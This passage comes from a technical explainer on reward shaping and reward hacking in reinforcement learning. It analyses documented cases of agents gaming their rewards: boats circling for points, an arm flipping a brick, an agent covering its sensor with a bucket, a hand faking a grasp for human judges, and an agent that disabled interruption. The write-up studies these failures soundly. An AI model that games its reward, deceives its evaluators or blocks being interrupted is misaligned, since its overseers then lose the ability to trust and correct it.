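The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then forms an unhackable pair with at least one reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided that the policies do not all have the same visit counts. The corridor has 64 deterministic policies. Only "always go forward" gets out from s0, and the other 63 have a task return of 0. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, going forward also has the highest shaped return, so the two rewards never rank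 a pair of deterministic policies in opposite orders, but they do for some pairs when the bonus is above the break-even value of 1.54.

This is somewhat reassuring for tabular Q-learning, whose greedy policies form a finite set. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so a designer still has to check any particular one. Skalse and colleagues show that safety can depend on small differences between proxies, using the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, while one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

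The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed environment and discount factor, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They therefore do not directly cover a robot with continuous movements, or a one-time bonus when the state has no record of whether the agent has received it. They also don't account for how much the agent would lose by following the bad policy or how likely training is to lead to it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy, even if the agent would almost never come across that policy in training. A proxy can therefore be hackable even when hacking is unlikely to happen.

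*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hacking. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits, and the best policy under the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy does. With coin-tossing as the reference policy and γ = 0.9, a repeatable bonus of 2 meets both conditions. The correlation between the shaped reward and the task reward is about 0.85, and the best policy under the shaped reward loops forever and earns a task return of 0, against 1.09 for coin-tossing.

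Under this definition, a bonus of 1 does not count, because the best policy still leaves the corridor. This definition is closer to the ordinary sense of the term than the stricter one is, but it depends only on the best policy under the proxy. A bonus of 1 would therefore be classed as safe, although 119 out of 120 greedy agents would get stuck in the loop.

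## Recorded cases of agents that collected the reward and missed the goal

Agents in experiments have also found loops and shortcuts like those in the corridor, which the designers did not expect. The best-known cases date from 1998 to 2017 and involve a bicycle, a racing boat, a robot arm and a cartoon bird. Some of these agents used Q-learning or a closely related algorithm, some used other methods, and for the rest too little has been published to tell.

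### Rewards the agent could collect again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning with eligibility traces. Sarsa is on-policy because its target uses the action the agent takes next.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Toryn Klassen quotes the passage in 2016 slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues.

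Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns a shaping reward proportional to the distance it gains towards a goal a kilometre away, with no penalty for moving away and no discounting. A lap with a radius of 50 metres takes the bicycle 100 metres closer to the goal and then 100 metres further away. Ten laps then earn as much shaping reward as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent can keep circling after that.

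Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 1 for each move that doesn't reach the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move forward makes a step forward and back worth +1 instead of −2. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent can eventually earn more by going back and forth than from any fixed reward at the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. If the agent had lost as much reward for riding away from the goal as it gained for riding closer, a full lap would have earned it nothing. The evidence for the circling is first-hand, but the quoted passage gives only the size of the circles and omits how many agents rode in them and how large the reward was.

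The 1999 paper also repeats a story about a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. The robot reportedly learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible, although the reward seems sensible because a team cannot score without the ball. The story is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about details such as the size of the reward or how the designers fixed the problem. It should not count as a case of Q-learning.

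Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a better-known loop in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn no points directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

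The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Its score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. This is better evidence that the reward was at fault than the comparison with human players, who might have cared more about winning the race than about the score.

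OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm in its post, so CoastRunners cannot count as a Q-learning case either. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent learns what such games usually reward, but the post includes no test of these on CoastRunners. OpenAI warns that training on many games could fail, because an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

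### Was the boat's reward a shaping reward?

OpenAI reported that the boat's reward was the game's own score. In the later DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) instead describe a shaping reward for hitting targets along the track, and say that it changed the optimal policy.

The difference affects what would have fixed the problem. If hitting targets earned a shaping reward on top of a task reward for finishing the race, the designers could have removed the shaping reward or replaced it with a potential-based one, which would have left the best policy for the task unchanged.

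According to OpenAI, the agent received no separate reward for finishing. Its task reward was the score, which already favoured the lagoon. Potential-based shaping would have preserved that preference and perhaps helped the agent find the lagoon sooner. OpenAI would have needed a different task reward, such as one for completing the course quickly.

OpenAI ran the experiment, so its account is the better evidence of what rewards the agent received. DeepMind's description makes sense only if finishing the race counts as a task reward that the designers intended but never wrote down. The targets would then be an intermediate reward for finishing, and the loop would be the same as the one at the corridor's key. But a theorem about adding rewards to a task reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue a goal the task reward leaves out.

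### The boat race as a controlled experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the boat race into a small, repeatable test. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, with an arrow in the middle cell of each side. The agent receives 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and −1 for every move. An episode lasts 100 moves. The program also keeps a score, hidden from the agent, equal to the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves.

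An agent that laps the track alternates between a net reward of 2 for moving onto an arrow and −1 for moving off it. An agent that keeps stepping on and off a single arrow receives the same sequence of rewards. Both earn 50 in an episode, but the first completes twelve and a half laps and the second completes none. Their returns would be equal under any discount factor, because the rewards match at every move.

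Leike and colleagues tested two agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is a Q-learning agent, a DQN with several later improvements, including the double estimate. They left out its usual n-step returns to keep it fully off-policy. A2C is an on-policy actor-critic method. They trained each agent for a million moves with 20 random seeds and γ = 0.99, and removed the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to earn a high reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure because they learned to "dither" instead of racing.

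The tie between the two behaviours may explain much of this result. Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned every value correctly. In the four cells without an arrow, going clockwise is the only best action. In the four arrow cells, continuing clockwise and going back have the same value, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties or on tiny errors in the estimates. The agent completes laps only if it chooses to continue in all four. If a fair coin flip permanently fixes each choice, 15 out of 16 agents will go back and forth somewhere on the track.

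Early learning can also favour going back. Suppose a tabular agent with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 starts just before an arrow, with all its estimates at 0. Its first move, onto the arrow, earns 2 and raises the estimate for that move to 1. The target for stepping back is now −1 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01. The target for going on is −1, because the agent has not yet learned that another reward lies ahead. Rainbow uses a neural network and begins by exploring at random, so these calculations are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

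In this respect the grid world is a milder problem than CoastRunners. Even a very small penalty for moving anticlockwise would make racing the single best policy, although a learner with noisy estimates might still miss the difference. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon earned the agent more than finishing the race could.

This is the best documented of the loops, because Leike and colleagues published the environment and described the training in detail. But they report the boat-race results only as curves averaged over 15 runs and don't say how many runs ended in dithering. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the same rewards with PPO, a policy-gradient method, finds the exploit by itself. Ten agents trained on the hidden score were well behaved, which suggests that PPO can learn to race when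 the reward favours racing.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also saw a language model fall into the two-cell loop.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their test may seem unfair, since the agent cannot know that stepping back and forth is worse than racing. They do not blame the algorithms, which were not designed to handle a faulty reward. They wanted to show how such a fault affects behaviour, and to encourage work on agents that follow the designer's intention when the written reward is incomplete.

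### Dying to replay an easier level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs away from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe how an agent can score more by losing a life. If it dies at exactly the right time, it repeats part of level 1, where it earns more than on level 2. They call this the "Score Exploit" and credit its discovery to earlier work.

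Saunders and colleagues trained their agent with A3C, an actor-critic method closely related to A2C, so this is not a Q-learning case. The exploit also requires no shaping reward, because the game's own points produce it. The only rewards they added were penalties meant to stop the agent from dying on level 1.

The behaviour looks like the loop in CoastRunners, but it has a different cause. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so an agent that plays it badly can earn more by going back to level 1. An agent that learned to play level 2 well would earn more by carrying on. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best available, and say that a human player would never get stuck in it. A greedy corridor agent is stuck in the same way when it keeps picking up the key even though the exit is worth more.

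Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the exploit with a second network that blocked moves likely to kill the runner on level 1. This network prevented the usual version, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die, by going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the coyote. The blocking network apparently failed to detect the danger there. Correcting errors in its training data reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, but the agent still died occasionally.

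### Rewards for a subgoal the agent has not reached

The agents in the loops did what they were rewarded for, but too many times. An agent can also receive a reward for a subgoal without reaching it if the program measures the subgoal badly.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacking, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick. Popov and colleagues therefore designed a reward that rises as the arm completes each part of the task:

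| State of the task | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching or reaching the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaching the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The algorithm was a variant of DDPG, which Popov and colleagues describe as based on Q-learning. One network estimates Q-values, and another learns to choose movements with high estimates. The second network is necessary because the arm and fingers have nine joints that can move at any speed within a range, so the program can't compare every possible action.

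While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures. Sometimes the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another case, it held the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. In the best-known case, it flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

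The grasping reward relies on the brick being well above the table only when the arm is holding it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face while the brick stays on the table. Measuring the height from a suitable point would remove this shortcut without changing the rest of the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues present the height of the bottom face as the stated objective of the stacking task, but Popov and colleagues say the error was in the intermediate reward for grasping. This is the reverse of the discrepancy over CoastRunners. In both cases, the retelling describes the behaviour correctly but is misleading about which reward was at fault.

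It is less clear why the arm did not stack the bricks. Suppose it receives only a reward of 0.25 per step for grasping and 1 per step for stacking, without discounting, and gets nothing for ten steps while it lets go of the brick. It loses 2.5 but then earns 0.75 more per step than it did by holding the brick, so it makes up the loss after four steps with the bricks stacked. With these values, an arm that holds on to the brick has not yet learned the value of stacking. But the failure occurred while Popov and colleagues were still designing the reward, so the values may have been different. With a smaller stacking reward or a longer gap, holding on could have been the best policy.

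The arm did not get beyond grasping when it was rewarded only for reaching and grasping, but it learned the whole task with the full set of rewards, which added one for bringing the held brick closer to the other. The best policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues documented the failures less thoroughly than this success, listing them in one sentence and showing examples in a video without saying how often each occurred.

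They also avoided intermediate rewards altogether by starting each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by a controller that had already learned the task. A reward for stacking alone was then enough, and every agent learned the task within a million steps. In the corridor, this would mean sometimes starting the agent in s5, from which a coin-tossing agent needs 12 moves on average to reach the exit, instead of 42 from the usual start. The method avoids the risks of shaping, but someone has to supply states from successful attempts.

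Leike and colleagues built an example in which the faulty measurement is the agent's own view of the world. An agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered. If the agent steps into a cell with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, so all the tomatoes look watered. Rainbow and A2C both learned to use the bucket and neglect the tomatoes.

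Human judges can also reward an agent that misses the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

### Would a better learner have done the task?

As with the loops in the corridor, better learning could have helped only in cases where the best policy under the reward was also the one the designer wanted.

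| Case | Algorithm | Related to Q-learning? | Would better learning have helped? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Sarsa(λ) | Yes | Probably not | Remark by the experimenters |
| Soccer robot | Not established | Unknown | Unknown | Second-hand story |
| CoastRunners | Not named | Unknown | No | Post by the experimenters |
| Boat-race grid | Rainbow, A2C and PPO | Rainbow only | Not reliably, because of the tie | Published experiment, results in plots |
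| Tomato watering | Rainbow and A2C | Rainbow only | No | Same experiment as the boat race |
| Road Runner | A3C | No | Yes | Paper that also credits earlier work |
| Flipped brick | DDPG variant | Yes | Perhaps | One clause and a video |

The bicycle entry is uncertain because it depends on the reward for reaching the goal and the discount factor. The flipped brick entry assumes that stacking earned much more than grasping, as it did in the published reward.

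None of these agents used the table-based Q-learning of the corridor. Rainbow, an off-policy Q-learner, is the closest to it. In the boat race, Rainbow failed in the same way as A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, which suggests that the choice of algorithm made little difference there. The two differed in another grid world, where A2C, but not Rainbow, learned to press a button that prevented anyone from interrupting it.

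Krakovna and colleagues argue that writing the reward correctly can become more important as algorithms improve, because a better learner may discover an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. CoastRunners fits this argument, since a weaker agent might never have learned to time its circles to the reappearing targets. In Road Runner, however, a better agent would have given up the exploit and moved on to level 2. Improved learning therefore removes some of these failures and exposes others, and there are too few cases here to tell which effect is more common.

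### What the cases cannot show about frequency

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of agents that satisfied a written objective without achieving the intended result. They concluded that such behaviour is common. The examples show that it has occurred in many different settings, but not what fraction of agents behave this way, because nobody counted the comparable agents that didn't.

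Uneven reporting makes the fraction harder to guess. Designers are more likely to write about a memorable failure, such as a boat that goes in circles while on fire, than about a shaping reward that worked, which would make failures look too common. On the other hand, some failures may go unreported because designers correct them early or never notice them, especially if they look only at the total reward. Çağatan and Zhao say that most known instances came to light only after the fact, which suggests that some remain undiscovered.

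There are also fewer independent observations than published accounts. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database covers the CoastRunners agent, but its only report is OpenAI's own post. DeepMind's article retells the same story. Leike and colleagues modelled their grid world on it and produced new evidence, but the database entry and the article added no observations of the original boat.

Even with a complete record, deciding what to count would require judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum that runs from the flipped brick to move 37, a surprising and decisive move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to separate undesirable solutions from desirable ones. For example, whether an agent that leaves the corridor through an open window has failed or found a better route depends on whether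 the designer wanted it to use the door.

Counting every run in the boat-race grid would give a failure rate for that task, but the rate would be weak evidence about shaping in general, because Leike and colleagues chose the task for its known loophole. To estimate how often shaping rewards go wrong, researchers would need to choose a range of tasks before knowing whether the rewards had loopholes, and then report every run, including those in which the agent did the task as intended.

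## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A penalty for putting the key down can stop the corridor agent from picking it up again and again to collect the bonus. Ng and colleagues worked out how large the penalty has to be. Their rule applies to any state of any task and makes the total shaping reward the same whatever the agent does.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually a guess at how close that state is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

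F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward, where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Ng and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The potential does not have to be a good guess for this to hold.

The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path. If the agent passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the discounted rewards are

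- γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀) for the first move,
- γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁) for the second,
- γ³Φ(x₃) − γ²Φ(x₂) for the third.

The term γΦ(x₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After N moves the sum has therefore collapsed, or *telescoped*, to

γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀).

If the episode ends in a state whose potential is 0, the first part is 0. If the episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards 0 and takes the first part with it. Either way only −Φ(x₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence the state it started in. The shaped return of every path is its task return minus the same constant, which gives

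shaped Q-value of an action in s = its Q-value − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the order of the actions does not change. Ng and colleagues reach the same identity by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the Q-values. It holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.1 short of the best task return.

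Without discounting, γᴺ stays at 1, and the theorem holds only if the agent eventually reaches a final state whatever policy it follows. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires the same condition, which the corridor does not meet.

### The corridor with potentials

Let Φ be 0 before the agent has the key, 1 once it has the key, 2 once the door is open, and 0 at the exit. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight out receives these shaping rewards:

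| Move | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 to s2, picking up the key | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.810 |
| s2 to s3 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| s3 to s4, opening the door | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.583 |
| s4 to s5 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.131 |
| s5 to the exit | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1.181 |

The last column adds up to 0, which is −Φ(s0). The agent gets positive shaping rewards when it completes a stage. A negative shaping reward on the last move cancels most of them, but the task reward of 10 on that move is much larger than this penalty.

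The agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the key and putting it down. From s1, picking it up earns 0.9 and putting it down a step later loses 1, so the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Without the discount factor in the formula, the shaping reward would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent would then earn 1 for picking up the key and lose only 0.9 in discounted terms for putting it down, so each loop would gain it 0.1.

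For an agent already in s2, looping forever is worth −1 and finishing is worth 7.29 − 1 = 6.29. If the designer made all the potentials a hundred times larger, looping would be worth −100 and finishing −92.71, but the difference would still be 7.29. The ordinary repeatable bonus, by contrast, changes the best policy as soon as it exceeds 1.54.

Although the total is fixed, the timing helps the agent find the exit. Suppose a greedy agent starts with all its estimates at 0, breaks ties at random and learns with α = 0.5. Without shaping, it needs 42 moves on average to reach the exit for the first time. With these potentials, it needs 15. It still wanders at random until it picks up the key, which takes 6 moves on average, but after that it makes each wrong move at most once.

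### What the theorem claims about other shaping rewards

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, and people often summarise it too strongly, as if every other kind of shaping reward changed the best policy. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. (It sets aside one familiar exception, which is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them.)

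For any shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some combination of transitions and task reward for which it makes the agent prefer a worse policy. The designer's own task may not have that combination. For example, a one-time bonus for the key is not potential-based when γ is below 1, but it can change the best policy in the corridor only if the window near the start is open.

The converse therefore applies when the designer doesn't know where the actions lead. In that case, no other form of shaping reward is sure to leave the best policy unchanged, though a designer who knows the layout may have many that do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In practice, designers turn to shaping when they don't know the task well enough to solve it, so they often lack this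 knowledge.

### Building a potential from completed stages

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which in the corridor rises from 5.905 for s0 to 10 for s5. Every "forward" move then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, including the last, where subtracting the potential of s5 cancels the reward of 10. Every "back" move has a negative shaped reward, such as 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539 in s3. The agent could choose correctly from immediate rewards alone, without carrying credit back from later steps. A designer who knew these values would not need learning, so practical potentials are rough estimates of them.

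Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step had a reward of −1, without discounting. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, which ensures that every policy eventually reaches the goal. They reasoned that an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Eight squares away, it is −10. They also tried half this potential, as an example of an estimate with a badly wrong scale. The agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping.

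Their second grid is a multi-stage task. The agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, and the state records which flags it has, as the state of a reward machine would. There are five stages, so an agent that has completed n of them has 5 − n left, and on average it is about halfway through the current one. If t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, this suggests the potential

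Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

With t fixed at 50, the potential is −45 at the start, then −35, −25, −15 and −5 as the agent collects the flags, and 0 at the goal. Because there is no discounting, the agent earns a shaping reward of 10 for each flag, 5 for the goal, and nothing for moving between flags. These stage bonuses leave the best policy unchanged because the agent cannot collect a flag twice and every completed episode earns the same total bonus of 45.

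Shaping again sped up learning, though a more finely tuned potential did better than this one. The formula is encouraging for designers because it requires only the number of stages, a count of those completed, and a rough idea of the length of the task. But it assumes that the stages are about equally long. If one flag were much further away than the others, the potential would measure progress inaccurately, which could slow learning but would not change the best policy.

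### Shaping as a first guess

In tabular Q-learning, an even simpler way to get the same effect as potential-based shaping is to add Φ(s) to the initial estimate for every action in each state s. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that starts with these higher estimates and receives no shaping rewards with one that starts without the added Φ(s) and receives them. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, the two make exactly the same changes to their estimates.

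In the corridor, the shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 everywhere, and the unshaped learner starts with 0 in s0 and s1, 1 in s2 and s3, and 2 in s4 and s5. Suppose both take the exit from s5 with α = 0.5. The shaped learner's target is 10 − 2 = 8, so its estimate rises from 0 to 4. The unshaped learner's target is 10, so its estimate also rises by 4, from 2 to 6. The proof extends this to every update by induction. If the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s) before an update, the temporal-difference errors are equal, so the tables still differ by Φ(s) afterwards.

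The learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, because adding the same number to all of those estimates does not change the differences between them. This applies to the greedy and ε-greedy rules and to the softmax rule, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability.

The result helps explain why the method is safe. The potential acts as an initial guess, which experience gradually overwrites. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora advises putting the potential into the initial Q-table and leaving the rewards unchanged.

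It also shows how a potential can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Making the corridor's potentials a hundred times larger amounts to giving s5 an initial value of 200 when its true value is 10, and the agent will need many visits to correct this. Initial values that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, which found that with low initial values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high initial values and a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

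Wiewiora states that the equivalence extends to Sarsa, other temporal-difference methods and eligibility traces. The result does not cover neural networks or continuous states, where there is no table of values to initialize. Potential-based shaping may still be useful there, since a program can compute a potential for any state even if it cannot set the network's initial output.

### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

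The proof relied on the last state having a potential of 0. This is easy to get wrong, because a designer who thinks of Φ as closeness to success will naturally give the goal the highest potential.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. From a state with potential 0, one action ends the episode at a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another ends it at a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

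The failure comes from the leftover term γᴺΦ(x_N) in the telescoped sum, which depends on where the episode ends and therefore on the agent's actions. It has the same effect as adding γ times the goal's potential to the goal's task reward. The term remains because the episode ends before the next step's shaping reward can cancel it.

Two weaker rules do not solve this. Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be 0 for moves *out of* a goal, which leaves the goal's own potential free. In a doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed making the shaping reward 0 for the move *into* the goal, but later rejected this because the states just before the goals can have different potentials, and the agent would keep those instead of the goals' potentials.

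The corridor with the open window shows the second problem. In this example the potentials are doubled, so s5 has a potential of 4, and the potential is 0 everywhere along the window route. If the program omits the shaping reward on the final move, an agent that takes the door keeps 0.9⁵ × 4 = 2.36 in discounted shaping reward. This raises the value of the door route to 5.905 + 2.36 = 8.27, so the agent prefers it to the window route, which is worth 8.1. With the final shaping reward of −4 included, the door route is worth 5.905 again.

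Papers differ on which potential to use when an episode stops at a time limit. Grześ requires a potential of 0 at whatever state the episode stops in, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, instead keep the usual potential. The better choice seems to depend on how the learning program treats the last state. If the limit is part of the task and the program counts the last state as worth 0, the potential must be 0 too. If the limit is only a convenience and the program bootstraps from the last state as though the episode continued, keeping the usual potential is consistent with that. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's setting, with 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term (the discounted potential of the last state) is at most 4% of the largest potential.

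### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, for instance by estimating it from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the agent can converge even if the potential does not, contrary to what some researchers had assumed. This requires the program to use each state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there.

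Suppose the potential of holding the key is 1 when the agent picks it up and drops to 0.5 before its next move. The agent received 0.9 for arriving, based on the potential of 1, so the shaping term for the next move must subtract 1 rather than 0.5. The terms then cancel as before, and the shaped return is the task return minus the potential the starting state had when the agent started. If the program subtracted 0.5, the agent would keep part of the shaping reward, and a potential that fluctuated in this way could again let it gain reward by going in loops.

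Devlin and Kudenko tested random potentials that never converged and report that the guarantee still held. But Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold for changing potentials, because initial estimates cannot reflect later changes.

The proof also concerns true returns, not the estimates in the table. Suppose the potential of s2 has risen from 1 to 3 since the agent last tried "back" there. Shaping has lowered the old estimate for "back" by 1, but it lowers a fresh estimate for "forward" by 3. Compared with "forward", "back" therefore looks too good by 2 until the agent tries it again. A program that replays stored moves can add a similar error if their shaping rewards come from an old potential. Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved the relation between how fast the shaping changes and how stable the learner remains.

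### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to advise on actions than to score states. For an agent whose goal is in the bottom right corner, they might advise "go right or down", but a plain bonus for following that advice can lead the agent to loop, much as the simulated bicycle did. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such bonus into a potential that changes over time.

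Their potential Φ(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state. The program learns it alongside the Q-values, as if it were the value of receiving the *negative* of the advised bonus A. Once this second set of estimates has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the bonus that the adviser wanted. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would nevertheless stay the same if Φ started at 0.

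The test used Sarsa on a 20 by 20 grid, with 50 runs of 100 episodes. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over time, as they discovered loops and stopped heading for the goal. Agents that received the converted advice learned much faster than agents without advice.

The two halves of the claim are hard to reconcile, because if the agent ends up receiving the bonus itself, on average, it should face the same problems as when the designer adds the bonus directly. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in the proof. The shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current potential of each action, but Harutyunyan and colleagues had used the initial potential, which is correct only for the first action the agent takes. An offset that differs between actions can change which action looks best.

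Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never converged on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The 2015 experiments could not have revealed the flaw because they used only good advice, and the method does speed up learning when the advice is good.

Adding the current potential back before comparing actions restores the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. With this correction, the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent given no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative, so the correction subtracts more from the advised actions than the earlier shaping rewards added.

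Policy invariant explicit shaping leaves the reward alone and uses the advice only to choose actions. It learns the value of the advice separately and adds it to the Q-values when the agent picks an action, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the agent is an ordinary learner. In the researchers' tests, the agent recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But they matched the schedule to the advice, reducing the weight over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, and a designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't do this in advance.

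### A constant that changes how the agent learns

Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that the agent should eventually learn, but it can change how long learning takes and how the agent behaves in the meantime. Even adding the same number to every potential can affect learning, although the differences in potential between states stay the same.

Subtracting 2 from each of the corridor's potentials except the exit's, which must stay at 0, can leave a greedy agent stuck. The potentials are now −2 in s0 and s1, −1 in s2 and s3, and 0 in s4 and s5. They rise steadily to 0 and the final move has no penalty, but an agent that goes back in s0, and so stays where it is, now receives 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. If a greedy agent with initial estimates of 0 tries "back" first, its estimate for "back" rises above 0 and it never tries "forward". It can get stuck in a similar way in s1 and s3. With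 α = 0.5, seven in eight greedy agents with initial estimates of 0 never leave the corridor, whereas all of them leave with the original potentials.

The theorem still holds, because staying in s0 forever and going straight out both earn a total of 2 in shaping reward, and going out also earns the exit's reward. The greedy agent never finds out that leaving earns more. In Wiewiora's terms, the shift lowers the initial estimates below 0, so moves look better once the agent has tried them, even though they have led to nothing.

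Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse this effect in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If all the estimates start at the same value q, the first update raises an action's estimate when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q and lowers it when the reward is smaller. A helpful potential should therefore give moves towards success shaped rewards above this threshold and all other moves shaped rewards below it. To achieve this, they add a constant to the potentials of all non-terminal states, which shifts the shaped rewards relative to the threshold.

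One experiment tested tabular Q-learning on a grid with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 were each tried with several constants. For each initial estimate, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps, so good information about the task was not enough by itself.

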